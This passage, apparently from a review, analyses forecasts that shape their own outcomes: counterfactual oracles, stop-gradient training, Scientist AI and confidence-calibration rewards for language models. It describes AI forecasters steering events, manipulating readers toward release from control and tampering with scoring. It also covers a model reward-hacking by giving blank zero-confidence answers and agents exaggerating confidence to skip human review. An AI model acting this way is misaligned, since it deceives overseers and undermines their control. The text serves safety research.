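In an online discussion of Hudson's work, a reader asked whether competing forecasters might try to make the world less predictable. Hudson replied that this would hurt all of them equally, so the effect would cancel out, just as the benefit of greater predictability does.

The other worry was that a forecaster might influence the outcome by means other than its forecast. For example, if everyone else expects Bob to win the presidency, a forecaster could bribe Bob to drop out and then bet on his opponent, Alice. Hudson agreed that forecasters with this kind of influence could use it to become more accurate than their rivals, but pointed out that, by default, a predictive model can only predict.

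That answer covers a system whose only output is a forecast, but not a human expert or an AI agent that can send messages and spend money. Competition can increase their temptation to influence the outcome. Suppose Bob has a 0.9 chance of winning and a rival forecasts 0.9. Under the plain Brier score, a forecaster who secretly pays Bob to withdraw cuts their own expected penalty from 0.09 to zero. If they are instead scored by the rival's penalty minus their own, the bribe raises their expected score from zero to 0.81. The gain is nine times as large if the rival doesn't find out about the bribe, but disappears if the rival finds out before forecasting.

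### Paying for an edge

Competition rewards forecasters for learning. In the rain example, someone who knows each morning whether the chance of rain is 0.1 or 0.7 earns an average of 0.09 a day against a rival who always says 0.4. Two equally well-informed forecasters earn zero against each other, but either would lose an average of 0.09 a day by giving up their information. The scheme therefore passes the informativeness test, although the principal may have to add a flat fee to cover the cost of research.

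Because the principal pays only for being better informed than the rival, a forecaster also gains by keeping the rival ignorant. A forecaster who learns which banks are weak has a reason to hide the evidence, or to plant false evidence where the rival will find it. The Brier score alone gives no such reason, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's forecast.

As with skill scores, the forecaster can also gain by making events more varied. Suppose one forecaster can foresee exactly which of 50 banks will fail, while a rival knows only how many will. If five fail, the first forecaster's average penalty is zero and the rival's is 0.09, a lead of 0.09. If the first forecaster causes another 20 failures and still knows which banks will fail, the lead grows to 0.25.

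## Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

A principal could keep the ordinary Brier score but apply it only to forecasts that nobody has read. An unread forecast can't cause a bank run, so the usual assumption behind proper scores, that the forecast doesn't affect the event, holds. Batch scores, repeated outcomes and competition instead change how the principal rewards a forecast that the public has already heard.

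A forecast that nobody reads is useless, so Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, choose at random which forecasts to hide. They considered oracle AI systems, which only answer questions, and made the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would lead readers to release the system from human control, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward.

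### A random draw after the forecast

The procedure works as follows.

1. The forecaster submits a forecast without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. A random draw seals the forecast with some small probability s.
3. If the draw seals the forecast, no person ever sees it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the forecaster according to a proper score.
4. If the draw doesn't seal it, the forecaster gets zero whatever happens, and the principal publishes the forecast. (If the forecaster is an AI system, it is shut down before anyone reads the answer.)

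Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle, because its forecasts describe a world in which nobody reads them.

Let q₀ be the event's probability if nobody publishes a forecast. Published forecasts score zero, so the expected score for a report p is s × S(p, q₀). Neither s nor q₀ depends on p, so under any strictly proper score the best report is q₀. A better-informed forecaster also keeps their full advantage on sealed days. In the rain example, a forecaster who knows each morning whether the chance is 0.1 or 0.7 still outscores one who always reports the base rate, by 0.09 on average each sealed day.

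*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the forecaster's answer in only one copy. The reward depends only on the other, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the copy where people read its answer.

The scheme fails the indifference test because the expected Brier score is still better when the outcome is more certain. But the forecaster can't use the forecast to make the outcome more certain. Suppose the bank in Example 2 has a 0.5 chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. Reporting 0.5 is then best, because a sealed forecast of 0.9 would be wrong. The forecaster would prefer reporting 0.9 to reporting 0.5 only if the bank's chance of failing without a published forecast were above 0.7, the midpoint between them.

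### The answer to a different question

In Example 1, the appeal has a 0.50 chance of success if donors hear nothing, so the best report is 0.50. When the principal publishes that report, the chance rises to 0.575, so the published forecast is wrong by 0.075. This is twice the error of the forecaster who exaggerates to earn a better Brier score, who announces 0.65 and is wrong by 0.0375. Although the forecaster has honestly answered what would happen if donors heard nothing, the scheme fails the honesty test because 0.50 is not a fixed point.

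A principal who knows how donors respond to a forecast can correct for this. If announcing p changes the chance of success by 0.25p − 0.05, the principal can add that change to the forecaster's 0.50 and solve p = 0.50 + 0.25p − 0.05 to find the fixed point, 0.60. But principals rarely know the public's response so precisely.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the problem with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With nothing published, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was not published, and its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the published ones. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and publishing that forecast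 raises the profit to 7.8. The only accurate public forecast would be 10.5.

Such forecasts can still be useful for comparisons. If the principal published forecasts for all 26 companies, and each company responded only to its own, every profit would rise by 30 per cent and the ranking would stay the same.

People who want warnings often want to know what would happen without a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants its predictions to be self-defeating. In the stylised outbreak example, no published forecast could be correct. But if the authorities act only if they hear a forecast, the correct value for the sealed forecast is 1. When the principal publishes it, the authorities impose social distancing and prevent the outbreak. The forecast then looks wrong, but it correctly described what would have happened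 if the authorities had not acted.

### How many forecasts to seal

Nobody can use a sealed forecast, so sealing a warning may mean letting an outbreak happen. But published forecasts aren't scored, so they provide no training signal. The best share of forecasts to seal therefore depends on how much the forecaster still has to learn.

Suppose an AI system will forecast N events of k different kinds, and has to learn the probability for each kind from sealed outcomes. If the principal seals a share s, there are sN/k scored outcomes of each kind. The average squared error of the learned probability is then q(1 − q)k/(sN), where q is the true probability. Let v be the value of an accurate forecast to its reader, measured in Brier points. If the sealed rounds come first, the total value of the published forecasts is

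(1 − s)N[v − q(1 − q)k/(sN)],

which is highest when s = √[q(1 − q)k/(Nv)]. (This calculation and the ones on leaks below are new here.) The table uses even-odds events and v = 0.09.

| Forecasts | Kinds of event | Best share to seal | Number sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 17% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.7% | 167 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 1,667 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.7% | 16,667 |

With a hundred times as many forecasts, the principal needs to seal only ten times as many. The principal can therefore seal a smaller share of the forecasts when a system answers many similar questions than when it answers a few unusual ones.

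A human expert may already have the knowledge but still needs a reason to use it. If the principal seals and scores only one forecast in 50, inspecting a bank's books raises the expert's expected score by 0.0032, instead of 0.16 if every forecast were scored. Multiplying the payments by 50 restores the incentive, but the expert is still unpaid for 49 forecasts out of 50.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go unread only inside the model that the AI system uses for planning. The system works out which answer would score best if nobody read it, and the principal can publish every real answer. This avoids withholding warnings, but the principal never observes what happens when an answer really goes unread, and so can't use such cases to check the system's model.

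### Leaks and other routes

Occasional leaks do little harm in the two examples. If one sealed forecast in ten leaks to the donors in Example 1, the best report rises from 0.50 to 0.508, compared with 0.65 if every forecast leaks. In Example 2, a forecaster would switch from 0.5 to 0.9 only if more than half of the sealed forecasts leaked. Leaks are more dangerous if the forecast comes with free text, because an answer can be both accurate and manipulative. Manipulation then doesn't lower the forecaster's score if the answer stays sealed, so even a small chance of a leak could make it worthwhile.

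Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that nobody can manipulate the automatic scorer. Their other design, a "low-bandwidth" oracle, restricts the system to a short list of safe answers, but scores answers that people have read. They warn against using it for questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, as announcing 0.9 does in Example 2.

When the draw seals a forecast, the principal may want to ask someone else, but this undermines the scheme. Suppose that whenever the first forecaster's forecast is sealed, a second forecaster's is published in its place. If the second forecaster reports 0.50 in Example 1, the first does best to report 0.575, because donors will have heard the second forecast. If each forecaster expects the other to reason in the same way, both will report 0.60. In Example 2, both could settle on 0.9, which would earn them more than settling on 0.5.

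The forecaster must also care only about the current question. Otherwise, it could use a published forecast to make later questions easier. If it announces 0.9 today, the bank may fail, and next month's sealed question about whether the bank is still open will be easy to answer.

Sealing doesn't protect against a forecaster who can influence outcomes by means other than the forecast. Someone who spreads rumours about every bank doesn't need to know which forecasts the draw will seal. Raising a bank's chance of failure from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.16 to the expected score whenever the forecast for that bank is sealed, the same gain as under the plain Brier score. If scores are positive, the forecaster also gains by tampering with the draw so that it seals more forecasts, since only sealed forecasts are scored.

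Finally, the sealed cases have to resemble the published ones. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors still test the treatment when the draw seals the forecast. A government might also refuse to let a lottery suppress its most serious warnings. If the forecaster can recognise the questions that the government will never seal, it has no incentive to answer them honestly. People can also react to a missing forecast. If a central bank publishes a recession forecast every quarter, a missing one could alarm investors, and the sealed forecast would have to predict that alarm.

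### Training that takes outcomes as given

The training method described earlier for AI systems also leaves the score unchanged. It fits forecasts to outcomes without tracing how the forecasts change those outcomes, and unlike sealing, it lets people read every forecast. Programmers implement it with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity, here the event's probability f(p), as a constant when calculating how to adjust the system.

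Such training settles on forecasts that researchers call performatively stable, meaning that no other forecast would have scored better on the outcomes that followed. Suppose the forecaster publishes p, and the event's probability becomes f(p). With that probability held fixed, a strictly proper score is highest for the report f(p). The published forecast is therefore stable only if p = f(p), that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

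The stop-gradient removes the term containing the forecaster's stake from the derivative given earlier for an influential forecaster's expected score, leaving only the pull towards the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, if G'' is positive, this pull is zero only at a fixed point.

A stable forecast is also easier to verify than the best-scoring one, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains. The principal can check 0.60 in Example 1 by announcing it for many appeals and seeing whether 60 per cent succeed, but checking that 0.65 gets the best possible Brier score requires knowing what would happen after any other announcement.

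Training moves towards some fixed points and away from others. In an online post about stop-gradients, Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for yes-or-no events, training with sufficiently small steps converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope of influence there is below one. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the slopes at the fixed points 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64, so training moves away from 0.6 and towards 0.1 or 0.9. A small difference in the first forecast can therefore decide whether the bank is likely to survive, because training that starts at 0.59 ends at 0.1 and training that starts at 0.61 ends at 0.9.

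Large steps can prevent training from settling. Suppose that each extra percentage point in a forecast of heavy traffic keeps enough drivers at home to lower the chance of heavy traffic by 1.5 points, and that the only fixed point, where the forecast matches the resulting chance, is 50%. A system that replaces its forecast with the latest observed rate goes from 60% to 35%, then to 72.5%, and eventually swings between 0% and 100%. If it moved only a small part of the way toward each observed rate, it would settle at 50%.

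Prediction markets can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader has little weight, the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. But a system that tries announcements at random and learns the average score of each will still learn to exaggerate, because the scores reflect each announcement's effect on the outcome.

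Training on historical data is another way to prevent forecasts from influencing the outcomes they are scored on, since today's forecasts can't change the past. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a system trained this way may never learn to steer outcomes, because steering would not have improved its score in training. How it behaves when it can influence an outcome still depends on what it has learned. They also warn that a system might change outcomes while finding a fixed point, possibly with bad results, and conclude that the safest oracles would predict only what they can't influence.

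### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The most detailed recent proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a predictor designed to have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out the research plan. It argues that if training succeeds completely, every question has a single correct probability given the system's model of the world, so the system cannot choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have.

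When a forecast affects the event, more than one forecast may be correct. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the prediction from the decision to publish it. The predictor answers questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if we announce 0.9?" Separate code, which people can audit, then looks for an announcement that matches the probability the predictor gives for that announcement. In Example 1 it would find 0.60. In Example 2 it would find both 0.5 and 0.9, and could choose 0.5 because the bank is then less likely to fail. If no announcement matches, the code can pick the one with the smallest mismatch. In the outbreak example that would be 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.5 because the authorities would not act on it and the outbreak would be certain.

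The code can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. Suppose the bank has an even chance of failing without a published forecast, and announcing 0.9 raises that chance to 0.9. The announcement multiplies the odds of failure by nine, so a strict enough limit would block it. If the bank already has a 0.9 chance of failing and the announcement changes nothing, the same limit would allow it. This distinguishes forecasts that reveal a bank's weakness from those that cause it, which no single-event score can do. But it works only if the designers have listed bank failures as a harm and the predictor correctly predicts how depositors will react.

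Bengio and colleagues require "consequence-invariant" training so that the predictor doesn't develop an incentive to influence events. The predictor learns from a fixed set of past records, and developers may not reward or select versions of it for what happens after deployment. They may not even choose the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, since that could favour a version that steers events towards its forecasts. Later outcomes may enter the records for a future training run, but only as ordinary observations.

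The paper illustrates the formal condition with a marker that moves one step left or right at each turn. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in this range is accurate. A forecaster could guide the marker to any chosen spot by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is to the left of the spot and 1/4 whenever it is to the right. The condition requires the forecaster's influence at any position to mirror its influence at the opposite position. This rules out steering the marker to a spot on one side of the centre but still allows steering it to the centre. For most real events, including bank failures, the two outcomes aren't mirror images, so it is unclear how much the condition would rule out.

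Bengio and colleagues prove that an ideal Bayesian predictor meets the condition. They also prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar accuracy, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward those errors. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed in practice, and the design is still only a set of requirements.

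The argument about coordinated errors also doesn't cover Example 2, where a single accurate announcement is enough to bring down the bank. The only protection there is the code that decides what to publish. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends Scientist AI as one layer of a wider safety system, but its claim that the design removes the predictor's incentives to manipulate people is stronger than the proof supports.

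The predictor also has to learn how people respond to forecasts, but old records may contain little evidence of how they would respond to a new and unusually trusted forecaster. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. They have not tested whether a predictor trained this way could anticipate a real bank run.

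## Language models trained to state confidence in their own answers

When a language model answers a question and then states the probability that its answer is right, it is forecasting an event it partly controls. It can easily make the answer wrong, for instance by leaving it blank, though it can't always make it right.

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get the best possible score by leaving its answer blank and stating 0% confidence. The blank answer is certain to be wrong, so the penalty is zero. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even when the model states its confidence honestly. An answer that is certain to be right, stated with 100% confidence, also has a penalty of zero, but it is much harder to produce than a blank one.

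Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a model to answer questions correctly, then continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. Its calibration became perfect but its accuracy fell to almost zero, because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### A point for being right

Their remedy, which they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is to add one point for a right answer. If the stated confidence is p, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one earns −p². If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

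q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)².

Stating the honest confidence p = q makes the second term zero, and a better answer raises the first. An honest answer with a 60% chance of being right now scores 0.36 on average, while a blank still scores zero. Like the earlier fine for bank failures, the extra point leaves the score strictly proper. But the honest-score curve is now q², which rises steadily from 0 to 1, so the incentive towards certainty favours right answers.

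Damani and colleagues prove that a model scores highest on any given answer by stating its honest confidence, and that among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right scores highest. Their theorem assumes that the stated confidence does not affect whether the answer is right.

The bonus for a right answer must be large enough that being right never earns less than being wrong at the same stated confidence. Otherwise, worse answers could earn more. Under the Brier score alone, a right answer given with zero confidence earns one point less than a wrong one, so a bonus of one point is just enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. Under a proper reward, the advantage of a right answer over a wrong one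 never shrinks as confidence rises, so the reward is safe if a right answer given with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The logarithmic score fails this check however large the bonus, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. With a one-point bonus, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less on average than a blank answer. If the weight of the Brier penalty is doubled, the same happens to answers with less than a 50% chance of being right.

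| Chance of being right, honestly stated | Brier alone | RLCR | One point, double Brier | One point, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blank answer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic version on a guessing game. The model received up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34%. But on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

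Tan and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy can vary between sets of questions. They trained a small model on HotpotQA questions with some of the paragraphs removed. Training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on the easy questions and 21% on the hard ones, while a reward with a doubled Brier penalty gave 53% and 10%. The same reward drove accuracy to nearly zero on one set of mathematics problems and made almost no difference on another. The theory can be used to identify risky rewards, but not to predict when a model will learn to exploit them.

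### Accuracy and calibration after training

For their main experiments, Damani and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In each response, the model reasoned about the question, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it, and stated a confidence. The training algorithm sampled 32 responses to each question and reinforced those that received a higher reward than average. They trained one model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. A third of the HotpotQA questions lacked both of the paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked one.

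| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, same kind of task | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

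The table gives the expected calibration error, which a model could also reduce by stating its average accuracy for every answer. But the RLCR model's confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50%, the same as chance, for the model trained only for correctness.

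On unfamiliar questions, an error of more than 0.2 is still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the confidences in answers that contradicted each other often added up to more than 1.

They also tried removing the model's control over the outcome by letting the Brier score affect only how the model wrote its analysis and confidence, so training could not make the answers worse. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08, but the confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones (53%). In principle, this method avoids the hazard without any bonus, but here it worked less well than RLCR.

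RLCR may make models less accurate on hard questions. If a model has a chance q of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is q². Raising that chance from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 to the expected reward, compared with 0.05 when correctness is the only reward. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On the hard questions in their four data sets, the small model trained with the RLCR reward was 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, though differences this small may be noise.

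### Later tests and rivals

A theorem about which behaviour scores best doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with RLCR. The calibration error fell, but the model did not get better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

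They trace this to the confidences that models state before training. In three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model produces, so a model that almost never states a confidence of 0.3 can rarely be rewarded for it. Damani and colleagues' own run with Qwen3-8B fits this explanation, since it left a calibration error of 0.23 on HotpotQA instead of 0.03. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more complete failure, in which the average confidence of a 14-billion-parameter model stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 training steps while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, however, and conclude only that calibration did not come easily.

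Wang and colleagues' remedy is to spread out the confidences before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value. This improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five training methods they tried, including RLCR. *RL-ARC* (2026) also builds on the RLCR reward, but uses confidence statements from the reasoning process as well as the one about the final answer.

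In a rival approach, the user states the required accuracy T, and the model either answers or abstains. A right answer earns 1 − T, a wrong one −T, and an abstention zero. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward for answering is q − T, which is positive only if q is above T. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach is closely related to RLCR. Suppose a model with confidence p answers whenever T is at most p. Averaged over all values of T between 0 and 1, a right answer earns p − p²/2 and a wrong one −p²/2, which is half the RLCR reward. RLCR's one-point bonus for a right answer therefore makes a blank answer equivalent to an abstention.

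Earlier attempts at this approach produced models whose behavior did not depend on the target. He and colleagues attribute this to a standard step in the training algorithm, which divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. If the sampled responses earned only two different rewards, this step erases the size of the difference between them, which carries the information about T. After they removed this step and gradually changed how strongly high targets counted, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

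He and colleagues also ran RLCR, having the model answer only when its stated confidence reached the target. Pooled over all test questions, RLCR earned the higher average reward with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214) and the lower one with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.236 against 0.261). RLCR did particularly badly on a set of obscure factual questions, of which the larger model answered only 9% correctly. Its accuracy on them fell short of the target by 0.367 on average, nearly as much as the 0.372 for a model trained only for correctness.

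### When the model can change the facts

RLCR passes the honesty and informativeness tests on ordinary questions. It fails the indifference test on purpose, since a model earns more when its answers are more likely to be right. This is harmless in mathematics because the only way to make an answer right is to find the right answer. (A model that could tamper with the marking would have another.)

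The same reward is dangerous if the question is whether a bank will fail this year. Suppose that the chance is 0.5, but that answering "yes" would raise it to 0.9, as in Example 2. An honest model expects 0.5² = 0.25 at even odds and 0.9² = 0.81 after causing the run. The gain of 0.56 is three and a half times the gain under the Brier score. Answering "no" and making the bank safe would earn just as much if the model could do it, because the bonus rewards being right, whichever way things turn out. (The calculations for the two examples are new here.)

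To make steering harmless, the principal has to reward the outcome people want. If the forecaster gets the extra point whenever the bank survives, an honest forecast earns (1 − q)² on average, where q is the chance of failure. This average falls from 0.25 when q is 0.5 to 0.01 when q is 0.9, so the forecaster would lower its own expected score by starting a run. But this requires that the principal knows which outcome is better and is willing to let the forecaster pursue it.

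A bonus for success can still make the forecast inaccurate if the forecaster influences the outcome through the forecast itself. In Example 1, adding a point for a successful appeal raises the score-maximizing announcement from 0.65 to 0.90, although the appeal's true chance of success is then only 0.675. RLCR avoids this problem because the model states its confidence after giving its answer, so the stated confidence can't affect whether the answer is correct.

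### Confidence that earns permission to act

An AI system's stated confidence can also determine whether it is allowed to act. For example, a coding agent might estimate the chance that a change will work and make the change without human review if the estimate is high enough. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that receives a strictly proper score for its report, plus a fixed benefit if the report leads to approval.

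In the running example, the principal gains from approving an action if its chance of success is above 0.4. Approval is worth 0.09 Brier points to the agent. Exaggerating by d lowers the agent's expected score by d², so the agent will exaggerate by up to 0.3 to win approval. If the principal approves every report of at least 0.4, agents with chances as low as 0.1 will claim 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.7 solves the problem, because only agents with chances of at least 0.4 will then report enough to be approved.

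| True chance of success | Report and decision with a bar of 0.4 | Report and decision with a bar of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4, approved | 0.2, refused |
| 0.5 | 0.5, approved | 0.7, approved |
| 0.8 | 0.8, approved | 0.8, approved |

With the higher bar, the principal approves exactly the actions worth approving. The general rule is to set the bar so that a forecaster whose true belief is at the break-even chance would lose as much expected score by exaggerating up to the bar as it would gain from approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score, whatever the mix of good and bad actions.

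The reports are no longer honest, since every agent with a chance between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7, and anyone who reads that number as a probability will be misled. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a principal can't avoid this by choosing a better approval rule. If the probability of approval rises with the report, a tiny exaggeration gains the agent more in approval than it loses in accuracy. A straight-line rule would shift all Brier-scored reports by the same amount (except near 0 and 1), so a reader could correct for it, but it would refuse some good actions and approve some bad ones. Separating good actions from bad ones exactly requires a rule with a jump or a kink. In the example, the probability of approval can climb gradually as the report goes from 0.4 to 0.7, but somewhere in that range it must rise by at least 6.7 percentage points for each extra point of reported confidence.

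These results assume that the agent knows its true chance of success and that the principal knows how much the agent values approval. If approval were really worth 0.16, agents with chances as low as 0.3 would exaggerate enough to meet the bar of 0.7. If it were worth more than 0.36, no bar would work, because some agents with chances below 0.4 would gain even by claiming certainty. For an AI system, this value may be very hard to measure. The principal must also score the reports on refused actions. This is easier in testing than in real use, where nobody finds out whether a refused action would have worked.

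*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) also considers the agent's choice of action. It shows that if some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the bar for acting without human approval, an agent can't always do all three of the following: choose the most useful action, report its chance of success honestly, and act without approval. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report below the bar leads to a refusal. The agent can then ask for help, exaggerate its chance of success, or switch to a safer but less useful action.

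They also analyze when incentives make exaggeration likely. With the Brier score, an agent exaggerates if the value of acting exceeds the squared distance between its true chance and the bar, after weighting each by how much it counts in training. More valuable tasks therefore encourage larger exaggerations, and when task values vary, there may be no single bar that separates good actions from bad ones. The agent need not reason strategically to exaggerate. They prove that when reports follow a symmetric bell curve, a common type of reinforcement learning pushes the average report above the truth.

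Researchers tested the theory in 540 configurations by sampling several responses from a language model and keeping the one that scored best. The results supported all five of their hypotheses, and they replicated the results with two other model families. But this method selects among finished responses without retraining the model, so it provides only indirect evidence about what a model would learn.

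Ordinary calibration checks could miss the problem. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.95 chance of success, the other half have a 0.75 chance, and the approval threshold is 0.8. An agent that always states 0.85 is perfectly calibrated and always gets approval, even though half of its actions should have gone to a human.

One solution is to have a separate critic, which gains nothing from approval, state the confidence. This restores honest reporting only if the critic has as much information about the action as the agent does. Lovén and Tarkoma describe another solution, in which the principal charges the agent exactly what approval is worth to it. This removes the agent's incentive to exaggerate and lets the principal lower the confidence required for approval to 0.4, but the principal again needs to know what approval is worth to the agent.

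The conflict arises because approval is worth the same to the agent whether the action succeeds or fails. If the agent instead earned 0.6 for an approved success, lost 0.4 for an approved failure, and had no other interest in approval, then approval would be worth q − 0.4 to the agent, which is positive exactly when the principal also gains. This is He and colleagues' reward with a target of 0.4, and a simple case of the utility-based pay described earlier for decision advice.

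## Medical risk scores and severe-weather warnings

In medicine and severe-weather forecasting, forecasts can change the records that people later use to judge them. A forecast of poor survival can lead doctors to withhold treatment, which changes the patient's outcome. A storm warning can affect whether anyone looks for damage afterwards, although it can't change the storm itself. The medical evidence is mostly theoretical, while the evidence on warnings comes from years of storm records.

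### A forecast that withholds treatment

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how a medical model can harm patients and still look accurate. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they lose the treatment, even though radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours.

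The paper gives no survival rates for this example, so the numbers here are invented. Half of the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 0.6 chance of surviving six months, with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 0.4 chance with radiotherapy but 0.2 without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so a model fitted to its records predicts 0.6 for the first group and 0.4 for the second. The hospital then treats only patients with a forecast above 0.5.

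The table includes the AUC, the most common measure of such models. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half.

| | Before the model | After, same forecasts | After, refitted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (slow, fast) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 |
| Actual survival (slow, fast) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2 |
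| Overall survival | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Skill score | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

One patient in ten dies because of the model, yet the AUC, the Brier score and the skill score all improve. Only the reliability term gets worse, and refitting the model to the new records returns it to zero. The refitted forecast of 0.2 is a fixed point because patients who receive it don't get radiotherapy.

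If the hospital treated everyone with a forecast above 0.3, patients with fast-growing tumours would be in the same position as the bank in Example 2. They would be treated after a forecast of 0.4 but not after a forecast of 0.2, and either forecast would be accurate. The expected Brier penalty is lower for 0.2 (0.16 instead of 0.24), while a reward for calibration alone would be the same for both.

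Forecasts of survival with and without radiotherapy would reveal the mistake. For fast-growing tumours they would be 0.4 with radiotherapy and 0.2 without it, and for slow-growing ones 0.6 either way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that make such forecasts, but fitting them requires large randomised trials, or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues propose to solve the same problem with their scheme of paying the forecaster according to the decision-maker's results. A forecaster paid according to survival would earn less by diverting treatment from patients who need it.

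### When a falling score is good news

The paper's general results concern a model that divides patients into two groups, with the mix of patients staying the same. Before the hospital starts using the model, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterward, they treat only the group with the higher forecast. If the treatment doesn't make the forecast outcome less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall after this change.

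This result holds however accurate the model was beforehand. Only one group's treatment changes, so the AUC rises if that group's outcomes move away from the other group's and falls if they move closer. Whether a rise or fall is good for patients depends on what the model forecasts and how doctors treated patients before.

| Forecast and new policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
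|---|---|---|---|
| Survival; treat those likely to survive | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
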